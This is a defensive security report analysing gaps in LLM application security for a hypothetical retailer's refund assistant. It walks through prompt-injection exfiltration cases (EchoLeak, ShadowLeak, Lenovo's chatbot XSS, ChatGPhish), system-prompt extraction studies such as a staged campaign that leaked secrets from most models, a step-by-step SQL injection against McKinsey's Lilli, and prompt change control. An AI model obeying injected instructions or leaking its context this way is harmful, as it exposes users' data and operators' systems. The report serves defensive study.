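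Because browsers load images automatically, the employee did not have to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it, and knew of no customer who had been attacked. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that the attack worked in a commercial product, but not that criminals used it.

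A gap analysis of Copilot could have correctly marked all three controls as deployed on the path. Testing several link notations would have exposed the second failure. Finding the third required asking what each approved site would do with an address supplied by a stranger. The retailer should ask the same about its own approved list, which might include an image-resizing service that fetches pictures from any address.

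Reddy and Gujral also link the outbound steps to SP 800-53 controls, including AC-4 (information flow enforcement) and SC-7 (boundary protection). MITRE's SAFE-AI lists six controls for indirect prompt injection, but neither of these is among them, so a team that looked only under that heading would miss both.

A content policy also can't block a request that never passes through the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent request a web address containing data from the user's inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so browser and device monitoring at the user's company might have recorded nothing. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Preventing it requires limits on outbound requests where the agent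 runs.

#### Lenovo's support chatbot

The failure at Lenovo was simpler. According to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), its researchers asked Lenovo's chatbot about a laptop and told it to answer in HTML, with an image that would fail to load and trigger a script. Lenovo's system saved the answer in the chat history without neutralising the HTML. The researchers then asked for a human agent. The agent's browser opened the history and ran the script, which sent the researchers the agent's session cookie, a token that keeps a person signed in.

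The support system's sign-in was the main control against the attacker, but someone with a stolen cookie does not need a username or password. Cybernews found that Lenovo had not properly sanitised the input or the output. Lenovo confirmed and fixed the scripting flaw. Cybernews also suggests that an attacker might have been able to run commands on other Lenovo systems, but its researchers did not test this.

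Strict limits on the characters that users may type, one of the measures Cybernews recommends, would be unreliable here because a model can write HTML from a description in ordinary words. Encoding the text where the agent's browser displays it would have stopped the script however it got into the history. A standard cookie setting that hides session cookies from scripts would have blocked this particular theft.

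The case shows that the retailer's own data-flow drawing is missing a sink. The drawing includes only the chat window, the refund tool and the email, but staff can also open past chats at the support desk, where the browser content policy for customers does not apply. The count of 24 attack paths therefore leaves out a path through the support desk.

#### ChatGPhish

In May 2026, the security company Permiso disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT that it called ChatGPhish. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page, the page could insert its own active links and images into the answer (The Hacker News, 2026). The browser fetched the images automatically, which revealed the user's IP address and browser type to whoever hosted them. The page could also add a false security alert or a QR code.

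Many companies filter the web addresses that office computers can visit. A QR code can get around this control because the employee scans it with a phone, which the filter may not cover. The underlying fault was that the program displaying the answer treated links from a stranger's page the same as ChatGPT's own text. Permiso's attack scenario was hypothetical, and the damage would depend on whether users followed the links. But people may be more likely to trust a link inside an assistant they use every day, and the retailer's customers could make the same mistake in its chat window.

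### Making output safe, screening it and verifying it

Suppose a retailer's AI assistant drafts this email, followed by an unfamiliar web address: "Dear Ms Khan, we have refunded £600 for your kettle. Track the payment here." Encoding the output ensures that nothing in the email runs as code. Content screening can flag the address and, if the customer is not Ms Khan, the name. But only a comparison with the order record shows that the kettle cost £60. Gap analyses often list these three measures as one control, so a team that only encodes the output can mark all three as covered.

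Screening works best with exact rules, such as requiring every order number in an answer to belong to the signed-in customer or forbidding payment card numbers in any answer. Screening for tone or subject usually needs a classifier, which produces false alarms, as injection detectors do.

Even exact rules miss encoded data. In NVIDIA's demonstration of a leak through an image, the text in the web address was encoded and looked like random letters, so a search for card numbers would not have found one there. Screening can also happen too late, because many chat windows display an answer while the model is still producing it, and the browser may fetch an image before the screening program has seen the complete text. The list of allowed destinations therefore has to work independently of the screening.

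Data can leak without appearing in the model's answer. *Silent Egress*, a blog article about agents, describes an assistant that gives a clean, helpful reply while sending data out through a web request that its permissions allow. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on sensitive information disclosure counts tool-call arguments as output and applies the same redaction rules to them. If the retailer's assistant later queries a courier's system, the team will need to screen those queries as well as the chat.

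Limits on where a tool can connect can also fail. In 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the way Anthropic designed Claude's web-fetching tool to prevent leaks, a design that had previously impressed Willison.

### What a schema check proves

A schema specifies the fields a message must contain and the form of each one. For the refund tool, it could require an eight-digit order number, a positive amount and a reason from a fixed list. A schema check rejects calls with missing fields or with text where a number belongs. It also improves security because those fields cannot hold a hidden command, but it cannot show that a refund is due.

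The schema accepts all 100 million possible eight-digit order numbers. If the customer has placed three orders, the order API's authorisation check allows only those three. If only one of them arrived damaged, the customer is not owed a damage refund for the other two, but a £60 refund request for an intact kettle would still pass both checks.

A more detailed schema helps only with fixed limits. It can cap a refund at £100, but it can't check that the refund is no more than the customer paid, which depends on the order record, or that the customer hasn't already been refunded, which depends on the payment history. Respan reports that OWASP wants a deterministic policy engine, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules, to recheck the intent and arguments of privileged calls when they run. The retailer's order API could recheck the arguments against its records.

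Intent is harder to check because no record shows what the customer wanted. An application can ask the user to confirm the order number and amount before it acts. This protects an honest user from instructions hidden in someone else's text, but it doesn't stop the retailer's dishonest customer, who would confirm a refund they aren't owed.

Free-text fields weaken a schema. If the refund call had a comment field for the accounts department, almost any sentence would pass the check and appear on an accountant's screen, making that screen another sink. The retailer should leave such a field out or encode its contents wherever staff view them.

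### Is this the easiest gap to close?

HackerDNA's view that web developers can fix output handling with familiar methods is well supported, since Shifat and colleagues found that the flaws behind these risks are of known types. Encoding, parameterised queries and destination lists don't depend on the model detecting an attack, so they would still work after an injection that no classifier caught. They are also cheaper to test than a model's behaviour. For the retailer's chat window and emails, this is probably the least expensive gap to close, and the team has no reason to wait for a better model.

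However, familiar methods help only where developers apply them. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described the leak through Markdown images in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's red team was still finding it in applications more than two years later. EchoLeak also shows that a large software company can apply the right kinds of control and still leave a gap in each.

New sinks for model output also keep appearing, and OWASP widened its 2026 entry to cover some of them even as the category fell to last place. Over six months of assessing AI agents, NVIDIA repeatedly found tools that allowed arbitrary code to run, among other failures. The Hacker News lists two 2026 flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, that could let a prompt injection run code on the host machine. A team that closes this gap will have to check it again whenever the application displays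 output in a new place or passes it to a new program.

Encoding can't make generated code safe, because the code is supposed to run. OWASP warns that coding assistants may introduce SQL injection flaws or recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for developers to install it.

If the retailer's developers adopt a coding assistant, their code review and dependency scanning will become output controls. The scanner would probably pass a malicious package published the day before, because nobody would have listed it as malicious yet. The retailer would need a list of approved packages and a person to check each addition. Code review would still apply, but if the assistant doubled the amount of new code, reviewers would have to do twice the work or spend half as much time on each change.

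## Gaps in protecting prompts and other hidden context

A chat answer can pass every check for scripts, links and malformed data and still contain the developer's instructions word for word. This is a failure of confidentiality, which concerns who can read the hidden context, while integrity concerns who can change it. OWASP's 2026 category, hidden context exposure, covers only reading, so a team that works through the ten categories can easily overlook changes to the hidden context. Yet someone who can edit the retailer's system prompt can set the refund rules, not just learn them.

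### What an attacker can learn

According to Invicti, OWASP's category covers the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article for the security company Akamai, Meiri (2026) adds user roles, permission models and workflow rules. The category therefore also includes the name and arguments of the retailer's refund tool.

*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, counts hidden context as exposed even if an attacker only infers or reconstructs it. For example, a customer could ask the retailer's assistant for a £90 refund and then for a £110 one. If the assistant mentions a manager only the second time, the customer can work out roughly where the limit is without seeing the prompt.

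### How readily models reveal their prompts

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested 363 models listed in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many suppliers' models through one interface. Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it, including through translation, poetry or riddles. The attacker was an AI agent that a researcher steered for most of the campaign. An attack succeeded if the exact code appeared in a reply.

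The agent extracted the code from 296 models. Another 17 were unavailable or couldn't hold a text conversation, so the share among the rest was about 86 per cent. Each stage of the campaign concentrated on the models that had survived the earlier ones:

| Stage | Models that gave up the code |
|---|---|
| Request to translate the instructions into French | 116 |
| Request to rewrite them in simpler English, keeping the code | 67 |
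| Five other prepared techniques | 51 |
| Two techniques from the research literature | 2 |
| The agent working alone for about five and a half hours | 59 |
| The agent with a researcher steering it | 1 |

The request for a French translation worked on 116 models even though the system prompt explicitly prohibited translation. The counts can't be used to rank the techniques, because the French request was tried first and later methods were used on harder targets.

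The 50 models that kept the code include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the last stage, roughly 2,700 conversations yielded only one more code, so the newest models from the leading companies are harder to crack. But a team can't infer resistance from a version number, since GPT-5 kept the code and GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 revealed it.

The experiment measured whether a model ever disclosed a random string, so it can't show how often a single attempt works. Nothing about a random string indicates that disclosing it would do harm, and some models may be less likely to disclose a labelled password. On the other hand, Serpa and colleagues counted only exact copies. A model that refused to print the string might still paraphrase a refund rule, which would be enough for a fraudster.

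Finished applications also leak their prompts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues sent known extraction prompts to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, ten times each (*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, 2026). When they couldn't get a developer to confirm a leak, they counted it only if at least seven of the ten replies were consistent and two researchers agreed. They found leaks in 1,064 applications (89 per cent), with a rate of at least 81 per cent on every platform.

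About 1.6 per cent of the leaked prompts, from roughly 17 applications, exposed access secrets such as API keys. The developer of a popular travel planner, for example, had written the key for a mapping service into the prompt. Another 2.9 per cent revealed developers' personal details, sometimes including phone numbers and home addresses.

### Telling the model to keep quiet

About 52 per cent of the applications that leaked their prompts had an instruction not to reveal them. This shows that such instructions often fail. It does not show whether they reduce leaks, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had such an instruction.

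In a controlled test, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*Just Ask*, 2026) put known prompts into four leading models of the time and scored how closely the text an attacker recovered matched the original in meaning. The average score was 0.719 without any defence, 0.676 with a plain "do not reveal" instruction, and 0.587 with a long instruction that described known extraction techniques. The two instructions reduced the score by 6 and 18 per cent, but the attacker may have lost more information than that, because even two unrelated prompts would probably score above zero.

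Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside three small open models. A model computes each new token by giving different weights, called attention, to the tokens before it. In successful attacks, attention had shifted away from the protective instruction and towards the attacker's question by the first token of the reply. Their defence shifts it back by inserting trained numerical inputs after the instruction. The retailer can't use this method on a rented model, because it requires access to the model's internals.

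Other strong defences made applications less useful. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models, plain protective instructions left leakage between 5.6 and 7.1 on a ten-point scale, with answer quality above 7. A defence called SysVec, which replaces the written prompt with a learned numerical one, cut leakage to 1.1 but also lowered answer quality to 4.4. A filter on incoming questions is easier to add. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes one, a classifier that gives each query a risk score. The classifier works well on crude single messages but is limited against attackers who adapt over several turns.

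### Treating nothing in the context as secret

OWASP's 2026 rule, which Invicti quotes, is to assume that "hidden context is discoverable" and that nothing in it is a secret. The rule also applies to a company that rents one of the 50 models that did not reveal the code, since Serpa and colleagues showed only that their own attacks failed.

Credentials are easy to move out of the prompt because the model never needs them, and the code that carries out a tool call can take the key from the vault. The retailer's category table lists the secrets vault beside hidden context exposure, but neither attack path in that category passes through the vault. A vault can't stop a developer from pasting an example call with a working key into a tool description. The team should scan the assembled context as well as the source code for keys, and replace any it finds, because someone may already have copied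 them.

The £100 refund limit is different because the assistant needs it in context to explain it to customers. The gap is that the limit exists only in the prompt. Hiding the prompt does not close this gap, because a customer who has never heard of the limit can still ask for £150 and may get it. Once the order API enforces the limit, a fraudster can learn from a leak only that claims of £99 avoid review. The planned cap on each account's total addresses that risk.

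A leak is therefore as serious as what it lets the reader do. SecureFlag calls exposure informational when the context contains no secrets or security logic. It calls exposure critical when the context contains credentials, or when authorisation depends on keeping it hidden, and an attacker can use this to reach a connected system. One of its examples is a support chatbot whose prompt gives the code for a premium customer tier, so anyone who extracts the prompt can try to pose as a premium customer. The retailer's team sets the grades in between for itself:

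| Leaked material | What the reader gains | Grade | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and tone | Nothing useful | Informational | Nothing needed |
| The £100 limit, once code enforces it | An amount to stay under | Low | A cap on each account's total |
| The refund tool's name and arguments | A precise target for injected instructions | Medium | Authorisation in the order API and a shorter description |
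| A code that staff type to waive the refund rules | Refunds of any size | Critical | Staff sign-in in place of the code |
| A working key for the order system | Access to orders without using the assistant | Critical | The vault, and a new key |

The retailer's prompt contains no staff code or key, so the team rated the impact of a leak at only 1 out of 5. The team has to check the prompt again after each edit, because that score would no longer hold if someone added a code or key.

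### Two prompts outside ordinary change control

The retailer keeps the prompt on a settings page instead of with its code, so a support manager can raise the £100 limit in the prompt without the approval a code change needs. Many gap analyses would still mark change control as covered because the code review policy exists and developers follow it.

#### Grok

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting unprompted replies on X about "white genocide". VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's response bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's internal policies.

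xAI already had a review process for prompts, but whoever made the edit got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February.

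This account of the cause comes from xAI, which had an interest in calling the change unauthorised. If it is accurate, a gap analysis a month earlier could have correctly recorded that xAI reviewed prompt changes and still missed that an employee could skip the review. An assessor can check for this by trying to publish a harmless edit without approval.

#### Lilli

The second case involves Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. In February 2026, the security company CodeWall pointed an autonomous attacking agent at it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* gives the steps:

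1. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints, the addresses at which programs send requests. Twenty-two required no sign-in.
2. One of these endpoints saved users' search queries to a database. The program passed the values safely as parameters but pasted the names of the fields straight into the SQL command.
3. The agent put SQL into a field name and used the database's error messages to refine it over 15 attempts, until it received live data.
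4. The flaw also allowed writing, and the same database held Lilli's system prompts.

CodeWall concluded that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one command in one web request, but it did not report that anyone had done so.

Parameterised queries alone could not have prevented this, because placeholders can stand only for values, not field names. Developers have to check field names against a fixed list. The retailer's schema validation makes this check on chat requests and would have blocked the same trick there. CodeWall reports that OWASP's ZAP, a common scanner, missed the flaw.

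McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and reports that the firm fixed it within hours. The firm's investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. CodeWall, which sells automated attack testing, says the data it could reach included 46.5 million chat messages. Both accounts could be true if CodeWall counted records without opening client material. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the exact attack inputs are unpublished, which limits what outsiders can verify. D'Angelo classifies the case as an application security failure because nobody had to trick a model.

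An enforced review would have addressed the Grok edit, but it would not stop an attacker who writes directly to the database. Lilli's prompts needed a separate store that the search function could not write to, and a check to detect changes.

### Change control for prompts

OWASP's *Development-time threats*, another part of the AI Exchange, treats system prompts as assets that shape behaviour. It recommends version control, restricted access, integrity checks on the running system, adversarial tests before release, and different people to write, review and deploy a change. Each measure has a counterpart in SP 800-53:

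| Measure | What the retailer would do | SP 800-53 control |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Keep the prompt, tool descriptions and model settings in the code repository | CM-2, baseline configuration |
| Review | Have a second person approve each edit | CM-3, configuration change control |
| Regression tests | Run saved attacks and genuine complaints before release | CM-3(2), testing of changes |
| Access restriction | Let only the release program write to the live prompt | CM-5, access restrictions for change |
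| Integrity check | Compare the live prompt with the approved version | SI-7, software and information integrity |
| Rollback | Keep earlier versions ready to restore | CM-2(3), retention of previous configurations |

All six controls are in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that has implemented it has to extend those controls to the prompt but doesn't need a new one. OWASP likewise lists system prompts among the assets that an existing security programme should cover.

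Under these rules, the support manager could still propose new wording for the refund policy. A developer would review it, and the release program would publish it once the tests passed. The reviewer should read the new wording as a rule and ask how a hostile customer could exploit it. For example, "Be generous when a customer is upset" may increase refunds that customers aren't owed, even though it looks like advice on tone.

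For the integrity check, the program calculates a hash of the approved prompt and tool descriptions at release and signs it. Before each request, the assistant's code recalculates the hash from the live text and verifies the signature against it. If verification fails, the code loads the last approved version and alerts the security team.

Anyone who can write to the prompt store must not have access to the signing key. If the retailer kept an unsigned hash in the same database as the prompt, an attacker with access like CodeWall's could replace both. The check also can't detect a bad edit that was approved, and it can't cover order notes, because they change legitimately with every order.

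Whether a changed prompt leaves a log trail depends on the system. CodeWall warns that it leaves none, but many databases can record every write if the team turns the feature on. OWASP suggests watching for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours. Such an alert might have flagged the 3:15 a.m. edit to Grok's prompt, although a company whose staff often work at night would get false alarms.

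The retailer should also prepare for rollback by versioning the prompt, tools and model settings as one set and practising restoring it, because an old prompt may mention a tool that no longer exists or rely on a model the supplier has withdrawn. Restoring the set stops further damage but does not recover refunds the bad version has already paid, so staff have to find those in the logs.

### Whether to publish prompts

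Some AI companies publish their system prompts rather than keep them secret. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, from May 2025, reports that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies checked that had done so.

A company can have good commercial reasons to keep a prompt private. Every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues examined contained enough of the task's logic for someone to copy what the application did. Such a leak would hurt a start-up whose product is mostly a well-written prompt. The retailer sells household goods, so a rival would gain little from its assistant's refund instructions.

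Secrecy can also slow an attacker down. Meiri describes attackers first asking an assistant what it can do, which tools it has and what it refuses, then using the answers to design an attack. In research on more than 170 assistants, Akamai found some that revealed such details while refusing direct requests for sensitive information. The company is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing, so it has an interest in the problem, but the reasoning is sound because a fraudster who knows the refund tool's exact name and arguments has less to guess.

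The delay may be short. Extraction took Zheng and colleagues an average of 4.8 turns with commercial models available only through an API, and 1.3 with models that hobbyists and small groups had adapted. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated answers agreed, and about two-thirds of the results were only vague descriptions, so a full copy would probably take longer. Extra turns also give the retailer more chances to notice the probing.

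Publishing the prompt lets outsiders examine each change, which was xAI's stated purpose. It may also discourage developers from putting a key or a hidden rule in the prompt. But it does not prevent an unauthorised edit, and a file on a public website does not prove that the live system uses the same text.

Extraction can provide a rough check that a published prompt matches the live one. Zheng and colleagues extracted the prompt of Grok 4.1 Fast and found a similarity in meaning of 0.89 with the one xAI had published, so the published text was probably close to the live one. However, a single added instruction, like the one in May 2025, might barely change the score. The signed hash inside the company therefore remains the more precise control.

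The retailer should publish its refund policy, which customers need, and can keep the prompt and tool descriptions private at no extra cost. It shouldn't adopt a defence against extraction that makes answers worse. Before each release, the reviewer can ask what harm would follow if the whole text appeared online the next day. This could happen, as Serpa and colleagues point to public collections that already hold extracted prompts from more than 30 AI products.

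## Who should own the security of AI applications

A prompt change at the retailer passes through a support manager, a reviewing developer and a release program. Most of the other controls also depend on several teams, and gaps tend to persist where one team's work ends and another's begins. The order note that triggers an undue refund, the worst gap in the retailer's ranking, crosses the work of six parties:

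| Party | What it controls on this path | What it may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Application security | The firewall and the yearly penetration test | The assistant's developers have dealt with prompt injection |
| Data science | The choice of model and the text that enters the context | The order API rejects refunds that aren't due |
| Platform engineering | Servers, access keys and logs | Product staff watch what the assistant pays out |
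| Product | The refund rules and the launch date | The security team has approved the assistant |
| Privacy | Which order fields may go to the model supplier, and how long logs are kept | Nobody will need old order notes |
| Model supplier | Training the model to resist injected instructions | The retailer limits what the model can do |

Even if all six do their own jobs well, the refund will still go out. Some of their goals also conflict. An investigator needs old order notes to reconstruct an incident, while a privacy officer has good reason to delete them. If nobody has the authority to decide, the logging system's default setting will probably remain in effect.

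The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that after an incident, the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider its customer, and the application team the model's limits. Unclear ownership may also be one reason Cobalt's customers left most serious LLM findings unfixed.

### Answering for a risk, running a control and testing it

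"Owning" AI security can mean any of three jobs. The accountable owner answers for a risk and may accept any risk that remains, so they need the authority to pay for a fix, change the feature or switch it off. An operator keeps a control running, as the developers of the order API will do with the check on refunds above £100. A tester tries to get past the control and records the result. The tester should not be the person who built the control, because builders rarely think to test for attacks they didn't foresee.

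CoSAI makes a similar division and adds a separate authority for accepting risks. Its main principle is that exactly one party is accountable for each component. Several people can operate or test a control, but if two managers are both accountable for undue refunds, each can reasonably wait for the other to act.

The framework doesn't always follow its own principle. It makes the agent platform's supplier and the application's developer share accountability for agents that work with little supervision, and many cells in its responsibility tables read "shared". A company that copies these tables has to divide each shared item until every part has one owner.

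The owner also needs real power over the application. In *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, reported that 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. The retailer can check the owner's power by asking them to switch off the refund tool and timing how long it takes. If the owner first needs another department's permission, the retailer should either give the owner more authority or make the head of that department accountable.

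### Four ways to divide the work

#### The application security team extends its remit

A company with one or two LLM applications can have its existing application security team cover them. Most published flaws in LLM software are of familiar types, and the team already knows how to review code, arrange tests and track fixes. Using the same team also avoids arguments over whether a flaw counts as an AI problem.

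This arrangement usually fails when the team gets the work without the time or skills for it. The team then applies the checks it knows, as the retailer's team did when it listed the web application firewall as a control for prompt injection. The team also has no authority over business rules, so it can report that the assistant will refund £150 without approval, but it can't decide who should approve such refunds. Deloitte describes the same problem for chief information security officers (CISOs), whose work now involves decisions that belong to other executives.

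#### A dedicated AI security team

It takes practice to design attacks that adapt to a model and to judge whether a low success rate is meaningful. A separate team can build these skills. Such a team is most useful to a company that trains its own models or runs many agents with wide permissions.

In an undated survey by Microsoft, 45 per cent of respondents had a dedicated team for AI security and another 35 per cent planned one. More than six in ten said the team would report to a security decision-maker. The 45 per cent is more informative than the 35 per cent, because companies can easily drop a plan and because Microsoft sells security products and recommends such teams in the same publication.

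If a team of model specialists owns AI security, other teams may stop examining anything with "AI" in its name. CodeWall's agent broke into McKinsey's AI platform, Lilli, through ordinary SQL injection. Model specialists could easily overlook such a flaw while the application security team assumed that the specialists were covering the whole platform. How McKinsey divided the work is not public, so the case shows the kind of flaw that could be missed but does not establish what caused this one.

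#### A platform team runs a gateway

A gateway is a program that all of a company's calls to models pass through. It can hold the suppliers' access keys, enforce spending limits, record each call and block unapproved models. If the company has 40 applications, the platform team can change a limit once instead of asking 40 teams to do it.

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), a survey of technology chiefs, recommends that platform teams run shared controls such as logging, identity, rollback and a register of models, while business teams answer for the results of each use.

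Companies make a mistake when they treat the gateway as complete protection. It could record the assistant's request for a £60 refund, but it has no record of whether the kettle arrived broken, so the order API must still check that. The gateway also covers only the traffic that teams send through it, and more than two-thirds of the technology chiefs said business units bypass the IT department to adopt AI. A fault in the gateway can stop every application at once, and an intruder in it could read everyone's prompts.

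#### Product teams own the risk, with security specialists embedded

When the product team owns security, the people who decide what an application may do are also responsible for the damage. The assistant's product manager could remove delivery notes from the context on the day a tester reports a problem, without waiting for another department. This suits companies whose applications differ widely, because knowing how to set a sensible refund limit doesn't help someone decide how a recruitment tool should treat a CV.

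A product manager whose bonus depends on launch dates has a reason to accept too much risk. Security specialists are also scarce. Three specialists shared among twelve product teams can give each team only a day and a quarter per week, and after a year with the same teams they may see deadlines in much the same way those teams do. The company therefore needs minimum rules that no product team can waive, and at least one tester from outside.

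### What the choice depends on

The number of applications mainly affects whether a gateway is worthwhile. Suppose a team needs ten days to build logging, spending limits and key storage into one application. If a gateway takes 60 days to build and two more to connect each application, it saves eight days per application and reduces the total work once there are at least eight applications. The retailer has only one application, too few to justify a gateway on these figures.

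An agent's permissions affect who should own its security. The product manager is usually a suitable owner for an assistant that only answers questions. If the assistant can pay out money, the owner has to be someone with authority over that money.

CoSAI grades agents from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions across several fields without supervision. The retailer's assistant would be L2 for refunds above £100, because a person approves each one, but L4 for smaller refunds if staff step in only for exceptions. The smaller refunds therefore need stricter evidence, including a monthly test of the off switch, even though each one puts less money at risk.

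A company that trains its own model has a stronger case for a dedicated team, because it has to run the model security controls itself. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 of the CSA matrix has 13 of these controls, including protection of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The retailer can leave most of them to its supplier.

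The work requires someone who can write 300 varied attacks and interpret the results. If nobody on staff can, a company with a single application can hire a specialist for a few days, which is much cheaper than recruiting a team.

The four arrangements can also be combined, because being accountable for a risk, operating a control and testing it are separate jobs. In a large company, product managers could be accountable for the risk, a platform team could run the gateway, and a small specialist team could test the applications by attacking them. The retailer needs less. Its business managers can be accountable, its existing developers can operate the controls, and its application security team can test them with occasional outside help.

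### Who owns AI security now

Survey results differ, partly because the questions differ. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology, and asked them who in their organisation would have to answer for serious harm or a grave mistake by an AI system. Acuvity, an AI security vendor, reported instead on who leads AI security, according to Security Magazine.

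| Answer | ISACA: responsible for harm | Acuvity: leads AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Board or executives | 28% | not reported |
| Chief information officer (ISACA: or chief technology officer) | 18% | 29% |
| Chief data officer | not reported | 17% |
| Infrastructure teams | not reported | 15% |
| CISO | 13% | 14.5% |
| Don't know | 20% | not reported |

Both sets of figures could be accurate, since a board can be accountable for harm while the chief information officer directs the work. In both, fewer than 15 per cent name the CISO, who usually leads in other areas of security. The 20 per cent who didn't know are harder to interpret, because an auditor may be unaware of an owner the company has named. Such an owner would still be hard to find during an incident. About a fifth of the sample was European, judging by the 681 respondents ISACA (2026) surveyed in Europe in February.

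For its larger study, IBM worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and territories between January and April 2026. Two-thirds said they were accountable for results in systems they did not fully control. The study does not include the wording of the question, and any executive whose company rents a model could truthfully say the same. The executives' organisations averaged $14.4 billion in revenue and about 33,500 employees, so the figures may not apply to a medium-sized retailer.

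IBM (2026) also reports that organisations that build controls into their AI systems have 25 per cent fewer incidents and deploy 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance. It isn't clear whether the 25 per cent refers to total incidents or incidents per agent. If it refers to total incidents, the rate per agent would be about 95 per cent lower (0.75 ÷ 16 is roughly 0.05), which is too large a difference to credit to governance alone.

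IBM cautions that these associations do not prove causation. Its measure of governance also combines ownership with six other features, such as access controls and rollback, so it can't isolate the effect of ownership. IBM sells AI governance products, so it has an interest in the result.

A smaller survey links clear ownership to confidence. The security research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published it (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*) after surveying 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. Among those optimistic about AI risk, 74 per cent reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40 per cent of the pessimists, according to Security Today (2026). The optimists were also more likely to control the AI security budget (81 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent).

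The 34-point gap in ownership is probably not due to chance, since the margin of error would be about 24 points even with only 30 people in each group. But the survey measured how CISOs felt, not how often attackers succeeded. A CISO with a budget may feel safer even if the company's security is no better, and well-run companies may simply have both clear ownership and good security.

Other figures show less than they seem to. HiddenLayer (2026), another AI security vendor, reports internal conflict over who owns AI security controls at 73 per cent of organisations, but "conflict" could mean anything from a lasting dispute to a single disagreement. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports the link stated in its title, but governance is arguably part of being ready, so a strong link between the two is unsurprising.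 Google commissioned the survey behind that finding, as Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025) discloses.

Companies are also appointing chief AI officers. In a survey of chief executives, IBM (2026) found that 76 per cent of organisations had one, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. A rise this steep may partly reflect a change in the sample or looser use of the title. If the officer's main task is to spread AI through the company, making them accountable for AI security as well creates the same conflict of interest that a product manager faces over launch dates.

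None of these surveys compares losses or successful attacks under the four arrangements, so a company still has to choose among them by reasoning about its own applications.

### What suppliers answer for

The CSA matrix divides responsibility between companies by role. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five:

| Role | What the company does | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
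| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The supplier of the rented model |
| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies a platform that connects and governs models | Nobody, because the retailer's own code does this |
| Application provider | Builds applications on top of models | The retailer |
| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | The retailer, as the model supplier's customer |
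| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying computing infrastructure | The company that hosts the retailer's servers |

The retailer is both an application provider and an AI customer, so it needs the guidance for both roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.0.3 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes an application provider responsible and accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it develops. The retailer therefore can't assign the missing refund check to its model supplier. If it had bought a finished chatbot, the chatbot's maker would be the application provider and the retailer would be only an AI customer.

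A column in the matrix gives the typical owner of each control. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that some controls belong to the model provider, some to the customer, and some to both. The retailer should start with the shared controls, because each party is most likely to leave those to the other. It should also check which version of the matrix each set of guidelines covers. The guidelines for application providers, published in February 2026, cover version 1.0.3, while Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), published in June, covers version 1.1.

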